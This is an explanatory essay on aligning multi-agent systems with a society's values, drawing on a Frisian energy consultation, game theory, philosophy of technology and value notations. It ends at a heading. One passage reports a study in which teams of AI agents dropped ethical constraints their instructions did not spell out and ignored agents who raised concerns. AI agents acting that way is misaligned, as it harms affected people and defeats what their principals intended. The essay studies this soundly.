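# Value Alignment of Multi-Agent Systems: Encoding a Society's Values in the Design of a System

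## What it means to align a system of many agents

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, human or artificial, who act in one environment under shared rules. Examples include road traffic and a team of AI programs that write software together. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identify four components: the agents, the environment, the rules of interaction and the way the agents are organised. Aligning such a system with a society's values means arranging these components so that the system produces results the society judges to be good by its own standards.

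For most of its history, research on AI alignment has looked at one agent at a time, as *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) points out. Researchers also use the term "value alignment" loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that some authors meant matching objective functions, others meant a preference among norms, and some gave no definition.

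### A town's energy policy

In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents about its future energy policy. *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (Spruit and Mouter, 2020) reports the answers of 1,376 of them. There were six options: the municipality could take the lead; residents could generate their own energy; the market could decide, with firms obliged to involve residents in their plans; large-scale generation could be concentrated in a few places; the area could specialise in storage; or it could supply the whole country with sustainable energy. According to TU Delft, whose researchers analysed the answers, participants saw a big role for the municipality and for themselves and were wary of the market. Most rejected the idea of supplying the country, though younger people were relatively positive about it.

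An *agent* is anything that makes decisions in the system, such as a household, an energy company, the municipality, or a program that runs a household's battery and trades power on its behalf. A *norm* is a rule of the system that permits, forbids, taxes or rewards actions and so changes their consequences. Examples are the duty on firms to involve residents and a levy on power drawn at peak hours. A *mechanism* is a procedure that takes in what participants report or do and returns a collective outcome. An auction is a mechanism, and so is a consultation combined with a procedure for turning its answers into a policy. The *mechanism objective* is the quantity or ranking of outcomes that the designer wants the mechanism to serve. For an energy policy, it might be the lowest cost per household, the greatest total satisfaction, or the best result for whoever does worst, and these objectives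 can easily lead to different policies.

### Values and value systems

A *value* is a standard, such as equality or safety, by which people judge states of the world or actions to be better or worse. Multi-agent researchers borrow much of this idea from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) lists six features of values: they are beliefs tied to feeling; they refer to desirable goals that motivate action; they apply across actions and situations; they serve as standards; each person ranks them by importance; and the relative importance of several values together guides what a person does. Values are broader than norms, which usually concern specific actions. For example, a ban on turbines within a kilometre of a village is a norm that could serve the value of care for the landscape.

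Schwartz's theory identifies ten basic values, which he thinks are likely to be universal because they help people meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and support the survival and welfare of their groups. He arranges the values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) lie opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Power and achievement (self-enhancement) lie opposite universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence). Hedonism shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement. An action that serves one value tends to work against values on the opposite side, so a designer can expect trade-offs even within a single person's values.

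The values need not come from Schwartz's list. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that any fixed list may not suit the context and leaves no room for values to change. In Súdwest-Fryslân, researchers inferred five values from the reasons participants gave: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

Choosing between policies requires a *value system*, which combines a set of values with a person's or group's interpretation of each value and the priority given to each. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, write it as (*V*, *A*, *X*, Ω), where *V* is the set of values and *A* is the set of alternatives. *X* is the person's *value interpretation*, a matrix with a row for each alternative and a column for each value. Each entry records how well the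 person thinks the alternative does under that value. Ω gives the person's priorities as a list of positive weights, one for each value, that sum to 1. The Frisian data they used cover 876 participants. Each participant's matrix has six rows and five columns, and an entry is 1 if the value is relevant to the option for that participant and 0 if not.

To see why both parts are necessary, suppose that two residents, Anke and Bouke, care about only two of the values, and both give landscape a weight of 0.6 and self-determination a weight of 0.4. Both think that home generation serves self-determination and that a few large wind parks do not. But Anke thinks that only concentrating the turbines protects the landscape, while Bouke thinks that rooftop panels protect it and wind parks ruin it. If each adds up the weights of the values that an option serves, Anke scores the wind parks at 0.6 and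 home generation at 0.4, and Bouke scores them at 0 and 1. They would give the same answers to a questionnaire about priorities but vote for different policies.

It is less clear whether a whole society has a value system in this sense. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) propose that a society has one agreed meaning for each value and several sets of priorities, each held by a different group. That definition does not cover Anke and Bouke, who disagree about what a value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people within one society and one field of application typically agree on meaning, which seems more plausible for choosing a train than for siting a wind park.

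### Faithful agents, disappointed owners

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows that a system of agents can be misaligned even if every agent serves its owner faithfully.

Suppose two households on the same street have batteries that share one cable, and a program runs each battery. When electricity is cheap, each program can hold back, or it can charge at full power and slow the other battery down. The table gives the euros that households A and B save, in that order. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses these numbers for the dilemma; the batteries are only an illustration.

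| | B holds back | B charges |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **A charges** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each program does what its household wants, which is to save that household as much money as possible. Charging saves household A 9 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if B charges, so charging is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both programs charge and each household saves 3, when each could have saved 6 if both had held back. Aligning either program more closely with its household would not help, because a program that held back alone would save its household 0 instead of 3.

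*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies settings in which several people, the principals, each delegate to a machine agent, and the agents then interact. It distinguishes problems of control, in which an agent fails to act in line with its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, in which the agents fail to work well together. The battery programs have no control problem.

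The result depends on what the households care about, and on their having a single round and no binding agreement. Suppose each household counted a euro saved next door as worth *w* of its own. If the neighbour held back, holding back would be worth 6 + 6*w* and charging would be worth 9. If the neighbour charged, holding back would be worth 9*w* and charging would be worth 3 + 3*w*. Holding back is better in both cases once *w* exceeds one half, so households that cared this much about each other would avoid the problem. A change in the rules could also solve it. A levy of 4 euros on charging at that hour turns the 9 into 5 and the 3 into −1, so even a purely self-interested household wants its program to hold back.

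Working AI systems show a similar effect, with more qualifications. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams of agents built on the same model. In each task, business success conflicted with ethics. Ten tasks asked for a consultant's proposal in a situation modelled on a real US enforcement case, and two were programming jobs. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, which for the proposals meant adherence to the developer's published principles. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal also scored the teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but that accounted for only about 22%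 of the gap in the model-graded scores.

The transcripts suggest that the failure arose when a manager agent split the job into parts and the agents who received narrow parts dropped any constraint that their instructions did not spell out. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. This failure differs from the battery case because the agents shared a goal and none gained at another's expense.

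The ethics gap varies by model and task. When Shen and colleagues switched to the later Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the proposals (from 0.483 to 0.045) and on a hospital treatment task, but persisted at full size on a news recommendation task. They found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) fairly objects that none of the studies of this kind establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a sceptic can still blame leftover flaws in the model. The battery example avoids this objection by assuming perfect loyalty from the start, so its arithmetic supports a gap between agent-level and system-level alignment more securely than the experiments do.

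### Agents' values, rules and outcomes

People who call a system "aligned" may be referring to the values of its agents, the rules they act under, or the outcomes that result. A system can be aligned in any one of these senses without being aligned in the others. With the levy in place, the battery programs pursue their own goals as narrowly as before, yet the street does well. A subsidy for solar panels may treat all applicants alike and still go mainly to people who own a roof and have savings. Zeng and colleagues mention traffic systems whose agents may put efficiency before fairness and so deepen social inequality. Those agents may be doing exactly what the designer asked, in which case the fault lies in the objective.

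One also cannot reliably infer a system's outcomes by inspecting its agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites work in which populations of interacting agents developed strong collective biases even though the individual agents had none.

Researchers differ in which of these they measure. Shen and colleagues scored what the teams produced. Sierra and colleagues define a norm's degree of alignment as how far it moves the system, on average, towards states preferred under a given value. They assume that agents may still act on their own values, which may differ from those the norm is meant to serve. They therefore evaluate rules by their outcomes and do not assess the agents' characters.

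### Where the subject comes from

The idea of designing rules for a system of agents predates language models. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated at each one might spend most of their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a *social law*, a constraint that all programmers accept in advance and can rely on others to accept, such as keeping to the right of the path.

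A social law restricts agents' freedom, which can make their tasks take longer. For robots moving on a grid of *n* by *n* cells, the delay depends on what they can sense. If they cannot sense one another, a law that sends them all along one fixed snaking route through every cell prevents collisions, but a robot may then need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a neighbouring cell. If they can sense others one cell away, a looser law modelled on road traffic still prevents collisions and lets them plan close to optimal paths. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, which means roughly that no known method is fast in all cases.

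All this work assumed that agents would obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) later conceded that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. *Electronic institutions* address this by enforcing the rules. Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, start from the economist Douglass North's description of institutions as the rules of the game in a society, and put software between the agents that accepts or rejects each action they attempt. They describe a system for Spanish-style fish auctions, in which the price drops four times a second until somebody bids. Buyers' programs could bid in several auction houses at once, with the same information and bidding opportunities as the buyers in the hall. Electronic institutions deliberately leave agents' internal workings unregulated. In *Communicating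 Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues let each agent decide when to speak, what to say and which activities to join.

Enforcement can ensure that agents follow the rules, at least for actions that pass through the software, but it doesn't determine which rules are worth having. Early work aimed for robots that did not collide and auctions that ran in good order, and few people would dispute those aims. When the aims are contested values, many people's views have to be combined into a collective one. This problem belongs to *social choice theory*, the branch of economics that studies *aggregation rules*, which are functions from many individuals' rankings, scores or value systems to a collective one. Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in the field, limits what any such rule can achieve.

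### The stages of the work

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues divide the inference of a society's values into identifying the values, estimating each person's value system, and aggregating the results. A designer must then build the system. The full process is roughly as follows, and a mistake in an early step affects all the later ones.

1. State the values. A word like "fairness" has to become something that one can check. Osman and d'Inverno's example, from a mutual-aid community, is that nobody asks for help more than 125% as often as they have given it. Such a test can be exact and still miss what the members meant.
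2. Estimate who holds them. The Frisian consultation found its participants through newspapers, social media, letters to 10,000 households and a market research agency, and the people who respond to such invitations may differ from those who do not.
3. Combine them. A single compromise may represent hardly anyone if the population falls into distinct camps.
4. Fix an objective. Whatever is hard to measure tends to drop out, so that a policy meant to balance cost against landscape ends up minimising cost.
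5. Write the rules. Agents may keep to the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose, or break it when that pays.
6. Test the outcomes. A designer who examines agents one at a time will miss what they do together, such as the herding towards early signals that *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* imagines in a prediction market run by AI agents.

In practice the order is not strict. The toolkit that Sierra and colleagues built for electronic institutions lets a designer simulate an institution with varying populations of agents before opening it to outsiders. If the results differ from what the designer expected, the designer goes back and changes the rules.

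## Can a design carry a value, or only the people who use it?

The stages above depend on the assumption that a designer can build people's values into a system of rules and programs. Philosophers of technology have long disputed whether this makes sense, mostly in discussions of physical objects.

Joseph Pitt, the most explicit defender of the view that technology is value-neutral, thinks a design does not carry values. A knife can peel an orange or kill somebody, and on this view only the use is good or bad. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that moves people to act, so values belong to people. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument this way. If an artefact really contained values, people could find them by examining it. They cannot, so artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. Pitt's best example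 is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, because it is hard to say whose value it would contain. The university president sees prestige in it, the players see a step towards a professional career, and the students see everything that is good about the place.

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that a design can settle who gets power or access before anybody uses it. Winner's famous example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, supposedly kept them low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who would have ridden them to Jones Beach. The history is doubtful. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews by Moses's biographer, and pointed out that American parkways excluded buses anyway and that other roads led to the beaches.

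Winner's better example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It saved five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. An estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. Nobody seems to have planned this, and Winner blames agricultural research that had long favoured big agribusiness. A smaller, cheaper machine might have had quite different effects in the same farm economy, and that difference would lie in the design. This is a problem for defenders of neutrality who blame the economy for the damage.

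Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues that Pitt's argument fails at its second step. Pitt asks what colour a value has and how much it weighs, which treats an artefact as mere matter. But engineers also describe artefacts by their functions and call some of them faulty, a judgement that physical properties alone can't justify. Someone who works out that the spikes on a city bench are there to stop homeless people sleeping on it has found a value, or a disvalue, in the bench. Under Miller's stricter test, an artefact embodies a value if a value-laden function requires certain of its physical features and nothing else reasonably justifies them. If Joerges is right, Moses's bridges fail that test, because the ban on commercial traffic and the cost of building higher would explain why they are low.

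Heyndels's reply is even stronger when applied to the rules of a multi-agent system. Nobody can describe a rule without saying what it permits or forbids, so the question of its colour never comes up. The stadium problem remains, because a council can pass one rule for five different reasons.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel published an account in 2020 that takes a middle position. Designers have *intended* values, which they aim at. The *realised* values are those that come about when the system runs. A design *embodies* a value if two conditions hold and are connected:

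1. Its designers made it for that value.
2. Proper use of it promotes or respects the value, and does so because of how they designed it.

A sea dike embodies safety from flooding. Although a bread knife can kill, it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it to kill. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its makers hoped it would. One fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car fails to embody safety, since misuse or freak conditions may have caused the crash.

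The distinction helps a designer decide what to fix. If a sound design produces bad results because people misuse it, the designer may need to change how they use it. If the design never embodied the intended value, the designer has to change the design. If the design causes a harm that nobody foresaw, such as discrimination, the designer may need to add another value to the intended ones.

Van de Poel applies the account to whole systems, which he divides into five kinds of component. The table shows what each kind corresponds to in the example of the street with the shared cable.

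| Component | On the street | Relation to values |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artefacts | Batteries, cable, meters | Can embody values |
| Institutions | The levy, as a rule that residents accept | Can embody values |
| Human agents | Residents, grid engineers | Hold values and can put them into designs, but embody none, because nobody designed them |
| Artificial agents | The battery programs | Can embody values, and can lose them again as they adapt |
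| Technical norms | Code that limits or charges for what the programs do | Can embody values, and can leave programs no way to disobey |

The whole system embodies a value if people and programs bring that value about by following the rules, and if this happens because of components designed for that purpose. The other components need not embody the value, and the residents need not personally hold it. Van de Poel concludes that designers should give as much attention to technical norms as to agents, and perhaps prevent a learning system from altering some of those norms. Such systems also need monitoring after launch because, as van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, their ability to learn and evolve makes them more prone to unintended consequences and harder to control than older technology.

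### The levy as a test case

The levy of 4 euros on charging at the cheap hour can embody cooperation, one of the values behind the Frisian answers. Van de Poel borrows a grammar for rules from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, which specifies who must do what, when, and what happens otherwise. In that form, battery programs must not charge at full power during the cheap hour, or else the household pays 4 euros. If both programs follow the rule, both households save more. If the municipality also wrote it so that neighbours would stop crowding each other out, the levy meets both conditions and embodies cooperation.

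Small changes to the story make the answer much less clear. One difficulty is deciding what counts as following a levy. If the levy is a fine, a program that charges has broken the rule, but if it is a price, a program that charges and pays has followed it. If it is a price, both programs could follow the rule exactly and leave each household with a loss of 1 euro.

Prices matter as well, because van de Poel's second condition assumes normal circumstances. The levy works because it exceeds the 3 euros a program gains by charging. If all the savings doubled, that gain would be 6 euros and both programs would charge again. Each household would end up with 2 euros when it could have had 12. The wording of the levy would be the same, and whether it still embodied cooperation would depend on which prices count as normal.

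The requirement of intention causes the most trouble. Suppose the grid company had introduced the levy only to put off replacing the cable. The households would save just as much, but the levy would not embody cooperation, because nobody designed it for that. If the council later kept it for the neighbours' sake, van de Poel could count the decision as a redesign, and the levy would then embody cooperation even though its wording had not changed. Programs can also develop norms among themselves. If two batteries learned to take turns, they would share the cable fairly every night, but the arrangement would embody no value, because nobody designed it.

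Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that accounts of this kind make embedded values opaque and leave no room for values to change. Klenk looks instead at *affordances*, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, agrees. According to an essay from the institute IEET, the philosopher David Morrow holds a similar view, that technologies are not always neutral because they change what options cost and so make certain collective action problems more likely. Battery programs are a good example, since they make it almost effortless to charge at the same minute as everybody else.

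Van de Poel keeps intentions in his account because without them an artefact would embody far too much, including the murders one could commit with a bread knife. An affordance account can partly answer this by counting only what a design makes more likely, though somebody must still decide what to compare the design with. The tomato harvester is a difficult case for van de Poel, because nobody meant it to concentrate the industry. He answers that once a harm occurs systematically, designers have a duty to redesign, and a technology they leave unchanged fails to embody the value it should have had. This answer is useful for assigning responsibility. The affordance view seems more practical for checking a running system, because a tester can observe which actions a rule makes more likely but may never discover a council's motives.

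### From a value to a testable requirement

*Value-sensitive design* is a method for deliberately building values into a system. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) describes it as identifying the values that matter and translating them into design requirements. Batya Friedman and others developed it from the 1990s, combining conceptual work on which people and values are at stake, empirical study of those people, and technical study of how a design helps or hinders the values. Designers are also expected to write the values down. Miller mentions a computer-game environment for teaching girls to program, whose design documents list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Such a record partly answers Klenk's complaint about opacity.

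For the translation itself, van de Poel proposed a *values hierarchy* with three layers: values at the top, general norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. (A norm here may be a loose aim for the designer, and need not yet be a rule that anyone can enforce.) Fairness on the shared cable could come down like this:

- **Value:** fairness between households.
- **Norm:** no household should regularly lose the cheap hours to its neighbours.
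- **Requirement:** over any 30 days, each battery that asks for power in the cheap hours receives at least 80% of an equal share of the cable's capacity.

An engineer can test the last line by simulating a year of demand and counting the 30-day periods in which some battery falls short. Each layer exists for the sake of the one above it, so a resident can find out why the figure is there. But each layer also adds content that the one above does not settle. Fairness does not imply equal shares, for example, since a household of six could reasonably argue for shares by need. The 80% figure is also a judgement, and a system might meet it while giving one household all its power in the last minutes before the price goes up.

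Designing for several values at once will often produce requirements that conflict. Chhogyal and colleagues point out that many conflicts depend on the options available. If a flimsy table costs $100 and a sturdy one costs $200, a buyer has to choose between frugality and quality, but the conflict disappears if the shop sells the sturdy table at half price. Similarly, a thicker cable might resolve the conflict between fairness and savings that no sharing rule could settle, if the street's residents can pay for it.

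Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) call value-sensitive design an established method but argue that it needs some modification for AI, and for machine learning in particular. A battery program that meets the fairness requirement in January may have learned by June to request power before it needs it, so engineers would have to repeat the test for as long as the program keeps learning.

### No specification covers every case

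A deeper difficulty, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield raise in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, is that an objective for an AI system is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. Economists have long known that contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, writing out the ones they do foresee is expensive, and a court cannot verify everything they might want to include.

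Contracts between people work anyway because law, custom and shared morality supply terms that nobody wrote down. Suppose a household hired a person to run its battery as cheaply as possible, and one evening charging it would cut the power to a neighbour's dialysis machine. The contract does not mention dialysis, but almost anyone would know not to charge the battery, and a court would be unlikely to accept the contract's wording as an excuse. A program whose only inputs are the price of electricity and the 4-euro levy will charge whenever that pays. If human rules serve human values partly because of things outside the rules, a designer who copies the rules into code will leave those things out.

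The objection rules out a complete specification, but a designer has other options. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can use the surrounding norms to fill in an incomplete instruction, as a human employee does. That would help with the dialysis machine, but much of the value would then lie in the agent's judgement, where it is harder to inspect than in the rules.

Van de Poel's table counts institutions and people as parts of the system, so the designer can also plan how people will fill the gaps in a rule. On the street, a program could stop and ask when it meets a situation outside its tests, any resident could suspend the levy for an emergency, and a panel could hear complaints and change the rule. These arrangements settle who will decide an unforeseen case and how quickly, but not what the right answer is, and the people who decide will bring values of their own.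 With such arrangements, a rule can carry a value through cases its author never imagined, but only while people keep carrying them out.

### Aligned for whom?

So far "the value" has mostly meant the designer's aim. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical question, how to encode values, and a normative one, which values to encode. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that this division leaves out too much. It starts from the economics of principals and the agents they delegate to. The *structural value alignment problem* can arise whenever a human principal delegates to an AI agent and either the agent's objective differs from the principal's true objective or one has information the other lacks.

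LaCroix sorts the failures along three axes:

- **Objectives:** the system optimises a stand-in for what the principal wants.
- **Information:** the principal cannot see or check what the system does.
- **Principals:** several people have a claim on the system, and they want different things.

Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another and can set it back, as when consulting more people makes the objective harder to state. LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the models are trained on arrest records, which measure police activity better than crime. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the models send more patrols there, which leads to more arrests. The residents bear the consequences but have the least access to means of correcting the models.

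Alignment is therefore always relative to some principal and a matter of degree. The levy is well aligned relative to the two households with batteries, but badly aligned relative to a nurse down the road who can charge an electric car only at that hour and so pays 4 euros every night. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides, and expects these questions to get harder to answer as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. LaCroix offers this as a structural claim, not a theorem. The contrasting case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which had a narrow target and few people with competing claims on it.

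People who disagree about whose values should count could still agree on a fair procedure for choosing objectives. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict between principals, but notes that the chosen objective may still be a poor stand-in for the intended values, that people may still be unable to check the system, and that those with more power and expertise will shape the procedure. Agreeing on a procedure therefore seems worthwhile but not sufficient.

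LaCroix goes too far, however, in concluding that degrees of misalignment are impossible in principle to measure for sufficiently complex objectives. LaCroix argues that a reliable measure of the gap between the stand-in and the true objective would already give designers a better stand-in. That rules out a complete measure but not partial ones. Without a perfect record of crime, critics of predictive policing could still show that arrests depend on where police patrol. A designer can likewise count how many nights the nurse pays the levy without a full theory of fairness.

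## Writing values down and estimating who holds them

Counting the nights the nurse pays the levy measures one effect on one person. A designer needs a general notation to compare the values of a whole population, or to let a program weigh one value against another. Researchers have proposed several notations, which attach numbers to different things, such as changes in the world, actions or policy options. Anything a notation cannot express will be missing from later estimates or combinations of people's values.

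### Preferences between states of the world

Sierra and colleagues describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. They represent a value by how much a person prefers one state to another:

Prf: *S* × *S* × *G* × *V* → [−1, 1]

Here *S* is the set of states, *G* the set of agents and *V* the set of values. For a person α and a value *v*, a positive Prf(*s*, *s′*) means that α prefers *s′* to *s* with respect to *v*, a negative number means the reverse, and 0 means indifference.

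The definition gives each person a separate function for each value, so people can disagree. One person's preferences can also be inconsistent, with state B preferred to A, C to B, and A to C. Nor do the scores have to add up, as Barez and Torr (2023) acknowledge in *Measuring Value Alignment*, which restates the definition for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. In their driving example, going from "safe" to "unsafe" scores −0.2 and going from "unsafe" to "accident" scores −0.4, but a direct step from "safe" to "accident" need not score −0.6.

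Nobody could fill in such a function by hand, because 1,000 states make a million ordered pairs for every person and value. Sierra and colleagues therefore tie each value to a set of properties and make the preference between two states depend only on how far each state satisfies them. For equality between men and women, the relevant properties would include equal pay and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. They leave to later work the general method for measuring satisfaction and turning it into a preference.

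### Four readings of equality

Their own example shows how much that last step matters. It is a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma from the street with two batteries. A state is a pair (*x*, *y*), the total savings of households A and B so far, and (*x′*, *y′*) is the pair after the next round. Sierra and colleagues offer four formulas for A's preference with respect to "equality":

- **Equal totals:** A prefers more equal totals. |*x* − *y*| / max{*x*, *y*} − |*x′* − *y′*| / max{*x′*, *y′*}
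- **Equality without loss:** A prefers more equal totals, but only if A's own gain is not lower. (1 − |*y′* − *x′*| / max{*x′*, *y′*}) · (*x′* − *x*) / max{*x′*, *x*}
- **Gain without inequality:** A prefers a higher personal gain, but only if equality is not lower. (*x′* − *x*) / (2 max{*x′*, *x*}) − (*y′* − *y*) / (2 max{*y′*, *y*})
- **Own gain:** A prefers a higher personal gain, regardless of equality. (*x′* − *x*) / max{*x′*, *x*}

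Suppose each household has saved 12 euros so far and there is no levy. The formulas then score the possible next rounds as follows.

| Next round | New totals | Equal totals | Equality without loss | Gain without inequality | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 18, 18 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Only A charges | 21, 12 | −0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Only B charges | 12, 21 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
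| Both charge | 15, 15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

If only A charges, the round scores −0.43 under one interpretation of equality and +0.43 under another. So a council and its contractor could both sign a document naming equality as the guiding value and still want opposite rules.

The formulas also don't quite match their descriptions. "Gain without inequality" should not reward A for pulling ahead, but it gives that round 0.21. When the totals start out equal, it rewards A for gaining more than B. "Equality without loss" gives the same round 0.24, although the totals become less equal. So a designer who has chosen a description still has to test the formula on a few cases to see whether it matches.

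### Properties, actions and options

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents competing readings of a value in one graph. A general label such as "fairness" is at the top, narrower labels are below it, and properties that a program can check are at the bottom. The paper's example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take. This can be tested by checking whether a member's requests are in proportion to the help she has offered, or instead to the number of times she was chosen to help. A community that supported older people rejected this reading because its older members mostly ask for help and rarely volunteer. That community understood fairness as an even division of work among the helpers.

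Each label or property can also have an importance score, which in Osman and d'Inverno's example runs from −1 (opposition) to 1. The scores are coherent only if the importance of a general label is an average of the scores directly below it. But averaging can hide a conflict. If the second community rated give and take at −0.9 and an even workload at 0.9, its score for fairness would be 0, as if its members did not care about fairness.

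Another approach is to judge actions directly. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) uses an *action judgement function*, which gives each action a number from −1, if it demotes a value, to 1, if it promotes it. At a Western funeral, wearing black promotes respect and wearing bright colours demotes it, while mourners elsewhere may expect white. Marc Serramia and colleagues, who study the choice of norms, use one function for doing an action and another for not doing it, which can distinguish generosity from duty. Lending a neighbour a car might score 0.8 if you do it and 0 if you don't, while keeping a promise might score 0 if you do it and −0.8 if you don't. These functions leave out circumstances, so driving fast gets the same score on an empty road as outside a school unless the designer lists the two as separate actions.

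The interpretation matrix and weights used for Anke and Bouke attach numbers to options. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with a finer scale, in which four friends choose between a private car and car sharing and rate each option from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety. One friend gives the private car 6, 3 and 3, and car sharing 2, 5 and 5, because he dislikes having no say over when a shared car leaves, is used to sharing, and drives badly. His weights for the three values are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the weighted sum is 3.6 for the private car and 4.4 for sharing. If his weights for power and safety were swapped, the sums would be 4.8 and 3.2, and he would drive himself.

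The notation separates beliefs about the options from priorities, as it did for Anke and Bouke. But every weight must be above zero, so the notation can't represent a person who is indifferent to one of the values or opposed to it. In a weighted sum, a high score on one value can also make up for a low score on another.

The exact numbers in the matrix matter too, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show with an abstract example that also fits the Frisian options. Suppose a resident thinks that wind parks are best for the landscape and worst for self-determination, that home generation is the reverse, and that storage is in between on both. Overall, she ranks wind parks first, home generation second and storage third. If the scores for landscape and self-determination are (1, 0) for wind parks, (0, 1) for home generation and (0.3, 0.3) for storage, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6,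 0.4 and 0.3, which match her ranking. If the score for storage is (0.3, 0.7) instead, storage is still in between on both values, but no weights can reproduce her ranking. Wind parks beat home generation only if landscape has the larger weight, and then storage beats home generation too. Somebody therefore has to find out how much better one option serves a value than another, as well as which option serves it better.

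### Rewards along a path

Some decisions consist of many steps, such as a drive across a city. For these, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each value a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The sum of these rewards along a route measures how well the route serves the value. A person *j* has one weight per value and acts on the combined reward

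*R*ⱼ(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁*R*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *w*ₘ*R*ₘ(*s*, *a*).

In one example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency (travel time) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel use), while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the centre and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway, although it is slower. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. If fuel were measured in units twice as large, its scores would halve, the totals would become −4.6 and −4.8, and the same driver would go through the centre. Saying that efficiency matters twice as much to her is therefore meaningful only once the units are fixed.

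The sum of rewards also doesn't reflect how they are spread over time. A household that loses the cheap hours on thirty scattered nights gets the same total as one that loses them on thirty nights in a row, unless the designer includes a record of past nights in the state.

### Identifying the values

In 2023, Enrico Liscio and colleagues proposed *value inference*, a scheme that divides the work into identifying, estimating and aggregating values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the scheme leaves out *value learning*, working out from human examples how well a decision serves a given value.

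Identifying values is hard because people seldom spell them out. The survey *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) describes values as tacit, subjective and hard for outsiders to understand apart from their social and cultural setting. Seven of the studies it reviews elicited values from people in co-design workshops, while others used requirements documents, prototypes or existing systems. Osman and d'Inverno have obtained values from both users and institutions. The users of uHelp arrived at fairness in design meetings, while for doctors and firefighters the institutions supplied the list. An institution's list is quicker to get but may omit whatever the institution would rather not discuss, and a workshop gathers only the views of those who attend.

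### Estimating each person's value system

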